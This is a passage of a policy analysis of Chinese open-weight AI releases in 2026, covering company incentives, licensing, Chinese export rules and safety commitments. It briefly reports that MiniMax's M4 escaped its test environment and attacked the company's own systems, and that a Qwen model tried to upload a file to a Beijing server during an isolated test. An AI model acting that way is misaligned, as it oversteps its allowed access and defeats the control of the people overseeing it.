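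### Moonshot and MiniMax

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it would try not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot had removed hacking data from the model's training. It reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on its internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the model it replaced.

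Moonshot aims only to avoid extending the absolute frontier in hacking, and it doesn't mention biology. That frontier presumably includes closed models, so Moonshot could publish the weights of a Kimi model that matches the best closed model at hacking, even on the day the closed model came out, and still meet its aim. DeepSeek is stricter in that case, because a model that matches the frontier set needs a recorded safety margin.

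MiniMax made a bigger sacrifice with its M4 model in December. MiniMax says M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, is the most intelligent model it has trained. In tests, M4 broke modern encryption schemes with no publicly reported breaks, found many unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that MiniMax then restricted some of the model's abilities in the general release and said it would offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

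This is better evidence of a safety motive than most earlier cases, because MiniMax found alarming abilities in its own model and withheld them from ordinary customers who would probably have paid for them. It launched M4 as a service first and planned to publish the weights a few weeks later, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). Once the weights are public, the main question is whether MiniMax removed the dangerous knowledge or only trained the model to refuse.

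Alibaba and Tencent have made less specific promises. Ma says only that both have reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse. Alibaba kept its large Qwen3-Max model closed in 2025 without citing danger. In early December 2026, it published the weights of a small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. A company that sells access to its best model and gives away smaller ones may keep dangerous models closed even without a safety rule, but it can change that policy as soon as the business case changes.

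| Commitment | Chinese companies involved | Does it restrict the release of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Z.AI and MiniMax | Yes, but only past thresholds that each company sets for itself |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Z.AI and others | No |
| Concordia and Shanghai framework, 2025 | DeepSeek borrows its red-line categories | Yes, for a developer that adopts it |
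| Open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, 2026 | Z.AI, as co-author | Advises suspending or postponing release in the red zone |
| Moonshot's stated aim, October 2026 | Moonshot | Only for models that are better at hacking than any other |
| MiniMax's restrictions, December 2026 | MiniMax | For some abilities of one model |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | DeepSeek | Yes, with conditions from L2 upwards |

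Moonshot's own aim allowed the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, because Mythos 5 was already four months old. Under DeepSeek's rules, the model would have been at L2 in hacking, or at L3 if no closed model on sale was clearly better. Moonshot would then have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval before publishing the weights. A committee that took the red lines seriously might well have asked for a longer wait than Moonshot's two weeks, but DeepSeek's policy would not have required one.

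## What do Chinese companies gain from releasing weights?

Publishing weights brings a little-known company users, computing power supplied by others, and some trust abroad. A company needs these most while its models trail the best closed ones. A company guided by profit may therefore stop publishing weights as it catches up, which is about when its models become dangerous. By late 2026, several Chinese developers were charging for large-scale use of their open-weight models, and Alibaba had kept its newest flagship closed. But Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest to the frontier, published that model's weights within two weeks.

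### Winning users and staff

Moonshot kept the weights of its first Kimi model private. The model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Few people in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that those later models wrote good code cheaply. In July 2026, Kimi K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

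A programmer can try a downloaded model without signing a contract, and a business that builds a product on it may later pay the model's developer for a hosted version. OpenAI and Anthropic have less need to attract customers this way because they are already well known. The American AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and other Chinese developers in April 2026. In Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), he calls their open releases a pragmatic way for fast followers to win attention and customers. He adds that they have learned from their frequent releases what outside developers want from a model.

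They also time releases to embarrass American rivals. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, shortly after American export restrictions had in effect banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Researchers were also angry that Anthropic had quietly added safeguards that affected their work. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thought Z.AI was taking advantage of the mood, as Chinese open-weight developers had done at every opportunity for a year or two.

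The adoption figures are large. Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded family of open models in the world, according to the state-run China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Z.AI's platform for hosted models passed 10 million developers in November, according to a headline in Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Neither figure is a good measure of income, since people who download a model pay nothing and many registered developers spend little.

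Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a less commercial reason in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said open source is more a cultural matter than a business one, and that giving work away earns a company respect and helps it attract people. He also argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, because others catch up. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups that open releases could help them find investors and talent. The evidence that open releases help with hiring is mostly testimony like this.

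### Borrowing other companies' computers

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A closed developer would have had to turn those customers away, but once Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, other companies could serve them on their own machines. Chan told Scientific American that releasing weights "unlocks" capacity that others have already paid for, and that American limits on chip sales make the strategy more attractive to Chinese developers.

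More than ten companies soon offered Kimi K3, including Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Many of them run the model on their own processors at their own expense, so Moonshot can use more of its scarce chips to train the next model. Lambert says in the Huxiu interview that most Chinese teams depend on Nvidia chips for training because Huawei's are good enough only for running finished models.

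Foreign hosting also eases distrust. Some businesses won't send confidential data to servers controlled by a Chinese company, but they may use the same model on Together AI's American machines or on their own. Some worries remain. In October 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open-weight Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Customers who run the model themselves can block such a connection, which is harder when someone else hosts it.

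One drawback of releasing weights is that when other companies host a model, its developer sees little of what customers do with it. Closed developers can learn from this activity, and Lambert thinks that is one reason American models are easier to use for programming.

### Pushing prices down

If anyone can host a model, hosts compete and the price should fall towards the cost of running it. Closed developers then have to justify charging more. Z.AI offered GLM-5.2 subscriptions at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans, according to *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026). Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison notes.

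Competition between hosts has had less effect than this suggests. Several sold Kimi K3 at almost exactly Moonshot's own price of $3 and $15, although their costs must differ. Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot had told them what to charge.

Cheap models also have both benefits and drawbacks for a company whose main product is models. They suit Alibaba better because it sells cloud computing. A business that builds on Qwen may rent Alibaba's servers, so Alibaba can earn money from a model it gives away. Webster mentions this only as a possibility, and a foreign customer can just as easily run Qwen on Amazon's servers.

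### Which Qwen models Alibaba opened

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised at the company's cloud conference on 24 September 2025 to keep its Qwen models open and make Qwen the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from the services around it. On the day of Wu's promise, Alibaba launched its most capable model, Qwen3-Max, without publishing the weights. The company has usually published its small and medium-sized models and sold access to the largest.

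| Launch | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion parameters | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Open |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Promised for the following week |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Closed |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

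Qwen3.8-Max is the exception. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba announced the model on 3 August and said it would release the weights a week later. Stan contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier flagships, which suggests that Alibaba did release them, but Stan overlooks Qwen3-Max, which was also closed.

Competition is a plausible reason for the exception. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, a model of similar size, exactly a week before Alibaba's announcement. Alibaba also planned to make money from its next open-weight model by taking a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from it, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026).

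On 16 November Alibaba went back to keeping its flagship model closed. Size doesn't explain the change, because the new flagship, Qwen4-Max, has as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba doesn't seem to have cited danger either. It said it had removed training data meant to improve hacking attacks and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both steps would normally make a model easier to publish.

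Alibaba didn't raise its prices either. Foreign customers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, a quarter less than for Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba gains from keeping the weights because every customer has to use its cloud. It can do without other companies' computers, whereas Moonshot probably can't.

### How Moonshot charges for a free download

Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only publicity from large businesses. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Lambert says hardly anyone complies with terms like these.

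Anyone may still download Kimi K3 and use it internally for free, but Moonshot asks for money from larger companies that sell access to it as a service. Such a company has to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earned more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. Meta's limit for Muse Spark Open is twelve times as high, though it also applies to companies that don't resell the model.

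Moonshot has asked large hosts for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. By late August it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, and the parties hadn't settled how to verify the hosts' sales or which usage data Moonshot would receive. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed.

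Suppose a customer sends a host 10 million input tokens and receives 2 million output tokens. At Moonshot's list price for K3, the customer pays $60. If Moonshot gets 30%, it earns $18 without using its own chips, and the host has $42 to cover its machines, electricity and profit.

Amazon's Bedrock service began offering GLM-5.3 in October and pays Z.AI based on use, another Yicai headline reports. According to TMTPost's *免费的代价*, open licences are becoming a way for Z.AI, Moonshot and MiniMax to charge customers abroad.

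Royalties give a developer a reason to keep releasing models, but it can collect them without offering a public download. Amazon already sells access to Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Once Moonshot has contracts with the big hosts, it could send future models only to them and collect the same royalties. It might collect more, because a host that gets its copy under contract can't ignore the licence as easily as one that downloaded the files.

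Contracts expose Moonshot to political risk because, as Interconnected points out, the US government could block or sanction a commercial agreement more easily than a free download. A company that fears losing access to American customers therefore has an extra reason to keep its weights public.

### Shareholders and new investors

Z.AI and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot is preparing to list. Their large losses are a concern for investors. In its prospectus, Z.AI reported a loss of almost 3 billion yuan for 2024 on revenue of about 312 million.

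Shareholders don't necessarily want closed models. Z.AI's shares jumped in June after it made GLM-5.2 open source, and rose more than 5% in October on news of the Amazon agreement. GLM-5.2 was also a strong new model, so the June rise may have had little to do with the open weights. The October rise is easier to interpret, because investors had just learned that Z.AI could earn money abroad from a model it had already given away.

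DeepSeek had long been free of this pressure because Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed it. That was changing by October 2026, when DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, or as much as $15 billion by some reports, in a round backed by Tencent (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Investors will presumably want a return on that much money, and it will be harder for Liang to treat publication as a cultural matter. DeepSeek still repeated its commitment to open source in its December risk policy.

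### The quiet autumn of 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Z.AI then published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Neither company released a major model for weeks after that. On 17 October Lambert wrote that the whole industry was asking where they had been, but he did not try to answer the question. If they were holding back finished models, whether for safety or profit, that would be early evidence that the gap was about to lengthen.

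The dates suggest something more ordinary.

| Company | Previous interval between main models | Time since the last one on 17 October | Actual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 87 days (Kimi K2.6 to K3) | 93 days | 99 days (K3 to K3.1 Pro) |
| Z.AI | 66 days (GLM-5.2 to 5.3) | 60 days | 97 days (GLM-5.3 to 5.4) |

When Lambert asked, Moonshot was six days past its previous interval between releases, and Z.AI wasn't late at all. Moonshot seems to have spent the time on post-training, since its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, covering hundreds of kinds of task. Some of the time may also have gone into safety, because Moonshot trained one version with its hacking data and one without. Neither company seems to have given a public reason for the quiet period.

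Z.AI did slow down afterwards. It gave GLM-5.4 to all subscribers to its coding service on 23 November, but said it would open the API once a safety assessment was complete. It planned to publish the weights "responsibly" but gave no date. GLM-5.5, a model about four times as large, was due in December, according to *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026).

Later that week, news outlets reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 might slip to 2027 because Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced computers outside China. Moonshot's interval between major models could grow from six months to twelve or more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) adds that closed developers' defences against distillation were also slowing both companies. If these reports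 are right, the gap may well grow in 2027, but because the companies need longer to catch up rather than because they are choosing to withhold models.

### Would success close the models?

An example shows why a company's interests might change. In it, hosts pay the developer 30% of what they earn. The figures are invented monthly revenues in millions of dollars, before computing costs.

| Situation | Revenue if closed | Revenue if open |
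|---|---|---|
| Well behind the best closed models | 10 | 12 from its own service + 30% of hosts' 30 = 21 |
| Near the lead, no equal open-weight model | 100 | 50 from its own service + 30% of hosts' 100 = 80 |
| Near the lead, a rival has published an equal | 40 | 35 from its own service + 30% of hosts' 60 = 53 |

Few people would pay an unfamiliar company for a second-rate closed model, so a company that trails the leaders gains by releasing its weights. If its models are close to the best, customers have few alternatives and will use the company's own service, so it earns more by keeping the weights private.

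Danger also rises at roughly that point, because the models best at programming tend to be among the best at hacking. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that China might find open-weight models too dangerous to release as they approached the level of Claude Mythos. If companies began withholding weights for profit at the same point, the gap would lengthen just as the models became dangerous, even if no developer cared about safety.

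But the second case assumes that the company has enough computers. If it can serve only $60 million worth of customers, it earns $60 million by staying closed and $80 million by publishing. This may be why Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro even though the model was near the lead. On this account, American chip controls favour openness both by keeping Chinese companies short of computers and by keeping them further behind.

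The third case is the argument that everyone will stay open. Once a rival publishes an equally good model, a company that keeps its own closed loses customers to the rival and protects very little. It may also be unable to close first, because users who want downloadable weights will move to whoever still offers them. As more companies close, the last open one can win more of these users. A Chinese company now competes for them with American companies as well as Chinese ones. The American companies include Meta and Reflection, which announced its first open model, Beam, in October.

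Alibaba's behaviour fits this argument in August but not in November. A week after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Alibaba promised to publish those of Qwen3.8-Max. But it kept Qwen4-Max closed, eleven days after TechNode reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was available to download. Qwen4-Max wasn't clearly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat it on programming tests, but on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2.

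So a company's closeness to the lead is a poor guide to whether it will release weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of a model that was behind Moonshot's on at least one important test, while Moonshot released the weights of one that was almost level with the best in the world. A company's other assets seem to matter more. Alibaba has its own cloud and many customers, while Moonshot needs other companies' machines and still benefits from the attention that open releases bring. Moonshot could also close its models to make more money if a stock-market listing pays for enough chips, or if Microsoft, Amazon and Google agree to host models that nobody else can download. Lambert expects some Chinese start-ups to run short of money and leave the business, which would reduce the competition that keeps the others open.

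### Telling profit from caution

If a company withholds weights for profit, we should expect it to do so for any model it can sell well, even a harmless one, and to sell the full model to anyone who pays. We should also expect it to publish a model's weights once it has replaced that model or a rival has released an equally good one, whatever the safety tests find. If a company is worried about danger, we should expect it to also limit what its paying customers can do, even if it loses sales.

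By this standard, Alibaba seems to have kept Qwen4-Max's weights private for profit, since it made the model safer and then sold it to everyone. MiniMax's handling of M4 looks more like caution, because the company withheld abilities from its own customers. GLM-5.4 is harder to classify because Z.AI is making API users wait for a safety assessment but had already given the model to every subscriber to its coding service.

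GLM-5.5 could be a clearer test of why Z.AI withholds weights, since the model will be much larger and Z.AI now has an American host that pays it. If Z.AI supplies the full model to Amazon and keeps the weights from everyone else, its motive is more likely profit than caution. Caution is the more likely motive if Z.AI finds a dangerous ability and removes it from the hosted version too.

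## Does the Chinese government want open releases to continue?

The Chinese government seems to want open releases to continue for now, but it has not promised to allow them for every future model. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both more open-source AI and firmer control of AI. In October, two ministries proposed export controls on China's most capable models. Under the proposal, a model would get permission almost automatically if its developer publishes the weights. There is no clear public evidence that officials have blocked a release. Government restrictions could affect the gap more than any one company's policy, because they can bind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI at the same time.

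### What the state gains from published weights

Chinese leaders want businesses to take up AI quickly. The State Council's August 2025 AI Plus plan aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Open weights should help, because a factory or hospital can adapt a model and run it on its own machines without paying the developer. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" so that all sectors could benefit (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*).

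Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's national AI plan of 2017, which predates the language models it now seems to endorse. In the plan, the phrase meant sharing technology in general.

Open weights also reduce dependence on American technology, though this is a weaker reason to publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so Chinese companies need domestic models anyway, and a closed model from Alibaba would meet that need. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer fails or comes under sanctions.

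Open releases make more difference abroad than in China. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Hall. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a rare opportunity for China to make the world dependent on its technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce.

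The government uses this popularity in diplomacy. In its 2025 plan for global AI governance, it called AI an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A year later, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, and announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, had been set up in Shanghai. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes open source as part of Beijing's case for its own vision of global AI governance. That case would be harder to make if the best Chinese models were available only to Chinese users.

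Open weights also help China respond to American chip controls. They ease Chinese companies' shortage of chips, and cheap, capable downloads threaten the high prices American companies charge. Webster sees that threat as a possible motive for the state, and officials who resent the chip controls may welcome it.

### The demand for control

Openness was the first of four points in Xi's speech, and the second was that AI must be secure and controllable. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he also called for better measures "to forestall loss of control".

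Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But she cautioned that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She could not tell whether talk of restricting Chinese models came from fear of what AI might do or fear that Chinese know-how would leak abroad.

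Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks officials have become more interested in safety because Chinese models have improved. While those models lagged, she writes, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. If she is right, official caution should grow with capability, which would lengthen the gap. She leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead on global rules has to sound concerned.

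Webster argued in August that Xi's line on open source was not a final decision, as some readers had taken it to be. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and the main generative AI regulation treats the two as equally important. Webster thinks officials accept that the two aims can conflict, insist on both, and have not yet decided how to balance them for open weights.

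He also points out that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk. This inference is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how they will treat the next model. Officials may have studied the risk and accepted it, or they may not have examined it closely.

### Which laws cover a download?

Most Chinese AI law covers services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer it to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there, so they do not apply to a developer for uploading weights alone.

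The registration system has the same limit. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and has to register with the authorities. Regulators could use this requirement to shut down a company's chatbot in China while the model's weights stayed on Hugging Face. The rule still affects open models indirectly. Chinese businesses that build public chatbots on downloaded weights also need approval, so a developer that wants them as customers has to train its model to satisfy the censors. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights.

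A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised version warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

China's ethics-review rules for research have been in trial use since December 2023. Institutions whose AI work touches sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee, and a few kinds of project, including models that can mobilise public opinion, need a second review by outside experts. A committee could therefore object to a model before it is published. But publishing a model does not itself trigger a review, and hacking ability is not among the grounds for expert review.

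China's cybersecurity law is also poorly suited to restricting open releases. It forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, and a model that also writes essays and accounting software is hard to describe that way. Amendments in force since January 2026 added general language about monitoring AI risks but no rule on model weights.

Officials may not need a statute to stop a release. Webster says they could do so "through legal or other means". A company that needs the government's goodwill would find it hard to refuse a private request, and outsiders might never learn that officials had made one.

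### The export rules of October 2026

Export control is the one legal tool that clearly covers weights. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China keeps one list of technologies that companies may not export and a longer list of those they may export only under restrictions. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. The final version does not seem to have come out yet.

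A model's core technology would go on the restricted list if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- The developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 was about a seventeenth of the first limit. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the second. The third matters most for the gap, because the release that ends the gap is by definition the best open-weight model yet and will nearly always be in the top ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 counts it as covered because of its ranking.

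The restrictions then depend on how the model leaves China. The commerce ministry set out the main cases in answers to journalists.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website run by its developer | Nothing; not a technology export |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An automatic licence |
| As newly published weights | An automatic licence |
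| As weights that are already public | Nothing; outside the controls |
| As unpublished weights on a foreign company's servers | A licence that officials can refuse |

The ministry says a company with an automatic licence can export almost as soon as it reports the export. So the draft would make it easier to publish a model for everyone than to supply it to one foreign company. If Moonshot supplied a future Kimi privately to Amazon and Microsoft instead of publishing it, officials would have to approve the deal. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is already in that position, because its weights aren't public and so the exemption doesn't cover it.

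The rules make more sense as protection for Chinese technology and companies than as an effort to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Rules designed mainly for that second purpose would look different, since a private copy on Amazon's servers is easier to control than a public download. 荣 sees the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up, as an important reason for the rules. Manus moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again.

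Danger does have a place in the draft. One of the technologies that companies could not export at all is the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and using AI to help find software vulnerabilities is on the restricted list. The ministry's explanation mentions attacks on critical infrastructure and the risk that "non-state actors" might obtain such tools. It is unclear whether a general model that can write working exploits would count as prohibited technology. If officials decided that it did, automatic licensing might no longer help, and they could stop a release without writing a new rule. (Pathogen technology is also on the prohibited list, but under biotechnology, and nothing in the ministry's answers connects it to what a model knows.)

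### Have officials held up a release?

The Chinese government has discussed curbing overseas access to the country's top AI models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, closed-door talks under the commerce ministry began in June 2026 and covered both open and closed models, with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI took part, and participants also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026)). Concern about Claude Mythos was part of the background to the talks. For anyone who publishes weights, the October draft is close to the mild end of the range discussed.

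One part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must now register certain transfers of the listed technologies before making them, including licences for foreigners to use Chinese intellectual property. The form has fields for the recipient and the destination country, so it suits a contract better than a file that anyone can download.

Registration seems quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the rule began, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot then published Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November. That model is a retrained Kimi K3, so it exceeds the draft's size limit, and it is also the one that matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. It was an obvious choice if officials had wanted to make an example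 of a dangerous release.

Other events could be signs of pressure but have simpler explanations. Alibaba attended the summer talks and kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, but its cloud business gains from exclusivity, and the draft would have given it an automatic licence to publish the weights. Z.AI has given no date for releasing the weights of GLM-5.4. The reason could be an official review, its own safety tests or a wish to sell subscriptions first.

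State media have at least become more favorable to delayed releases. In the *Global Times*, Ma described MiniMax and DeepSeek's decisions to delay releasing weights as a way to balance innovation and security, under a headline about Chinese firms strengthening their security measures. Other companies can take a state newspaper's approval as a sign that they won't look unpatriotic if they hold a model back, though it isn't an instruction to do so.

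### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026 for their second summit of the year. They launched a government dialogue on AI but left the larger contest over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is unclear whether the dialogue has met.

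The two governments also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)). The announced results don't seem to include any commitment on open-weight models. If someone used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the channel could help officials share what they knew, but it would not let them recall weights that had already been released.

A deal on weights would be hard to reach. Two weeks before the summit, American agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying American models. In his July speech, Xi had opposed stretching the concept of national security too far in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American controls. Chinese officials would probably want something in return for restraint, such as more chips. Those chips would help Chinese developers catch up, so the gap might not grow at all.

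### Danger at home against influence abroad

A Chinese power company is as exposed as an American one to an attacker who runs Kimi on rented machines in a third country. China's identity checks and internet controls wouldn't reach that attacker. Officials therefore have a self-interested reason to keep a sufficiently dangerous model private, whatever they think of international AI safety. Webster considers cyber threats to Chinese interests an entirely possible reason for a crackdown, though he judged in August that they had not yet been enough to prompt one.

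He doubts the other common theory, that the Communist Party will ban open models because dissidents could use them. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to get through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The Party's controls apply to the platforms where people communicate, so a private copy of a model is of limited use to a dissident.

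Mark Witzke told Shen that China might find open-weight models too dangerous to publish once they approached Mythos. In a first test of that forecast, Kimi K3.1 Pro approached Mythos at one kind of hacking, and no ban followed. This counts against the forecast, but not decisively, because American officials and companies also took some time to react to Mythos, and nobody has publicly tied a serious attack on China to a Chinese model.

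Schaefer expected open releases to continue, with more testing before release and stricter rules about what companies may publish. The October draft fits her forecast of continued releases better than her forecast of tighter controls, since it would require registration and a licence but apparently no safety test. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke was more wary in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing was leaving the supply of models open while making clear that it could close it off.

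If the Chinese government banned open releases, Chinese closed models would have to compete with American ones mainly on quality, where most of them still trail, and their developers would have to serve users worldwide with a limited stock of chips. A ban would also weaken China's diplomatic argument about sharing AI with poorer countries.

A delay would do much less harm. Moonshot can't easily wait two months, because Z.AI might publish first and take its users. Officials don't care much which Chinese company wins those users, and they can make every Chinese developer wait. A foreign business that gets the weights eight weeks late will probably still use them if the best alternative is another Chinese model that is just as late. The main harm would be losing users to American open-weight developers such as Meta.

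MiniMax reserved some of M4's abilities for selected Chinese research institutions, and such a delay might look similar. Officials worried about the security of Chinese networks could require developers to give Chinese defenders early access, and still allow publication later. This seems more likely than a permanent ban, and it would directly increase how long developers withhold models.

Officials could also restrict models for reasons unrelated to danger. When China added battery technologies to the export catalogue in 2025, CSET took it as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them. If Chinese models overtook American ones, the government might begin to guard them as an advantage, and openness would no longer be their main appeal. The gap as defined here would then be less meaningful, because the most capable closed models would be Chinese.

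### Signs of a change of course

The final export catalogue is the first thing to check. If it keeps automatic licences for open releases, officials have chosen to monitor open releases rather than restrict them for now. It would be a real change if officials dropped the automatic licences, required a test of a model's hacking or biology capabilities before granting a licence, or stated that a model able to write exploits counts as prohibited malicious-code technology.

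The government might refuse to approve a release without changing its written rules. The clearest evidence would be if DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI sold access to a finished model through an API for months while saying it was waiting for approval to publish the weights. One such case could have a commercial explanation, but several at once, from companies with different finances, would be hard to explain without official pressure.

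A binding rule on models themselves, rather than services, would also matter, especially if it required a state laboratory to test the weights before publication. A joint American and Chinese statement that mentioned weights would matter too. The most likely trigger for any of these changes is a damaging attack on Chinese infrastructure that investigators trace to a Chinese open-weight model. That model would already be public, so a new rule could only delay the release of its successors.

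## Will American or European rules keep weights from being released?

Existing rules are unlikely to stop many releases. State laws in the US make developers publish safety plans and risk assessments, but they set no level of danger at which weights have to stay private. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but that doesn't affect copies people already have. Three proposals in Congress would let the US government block a release, but none is law. All these rules are easier to enforce against companies with staff and money in the West than against Chinese developers, who now publish the strongest open-weight models.

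### Washington's position since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. It argued that start-ups and researchers benefit from models they can run themselves, and that American open models could become a global standard. It left developers to decide whether to publish their weights.

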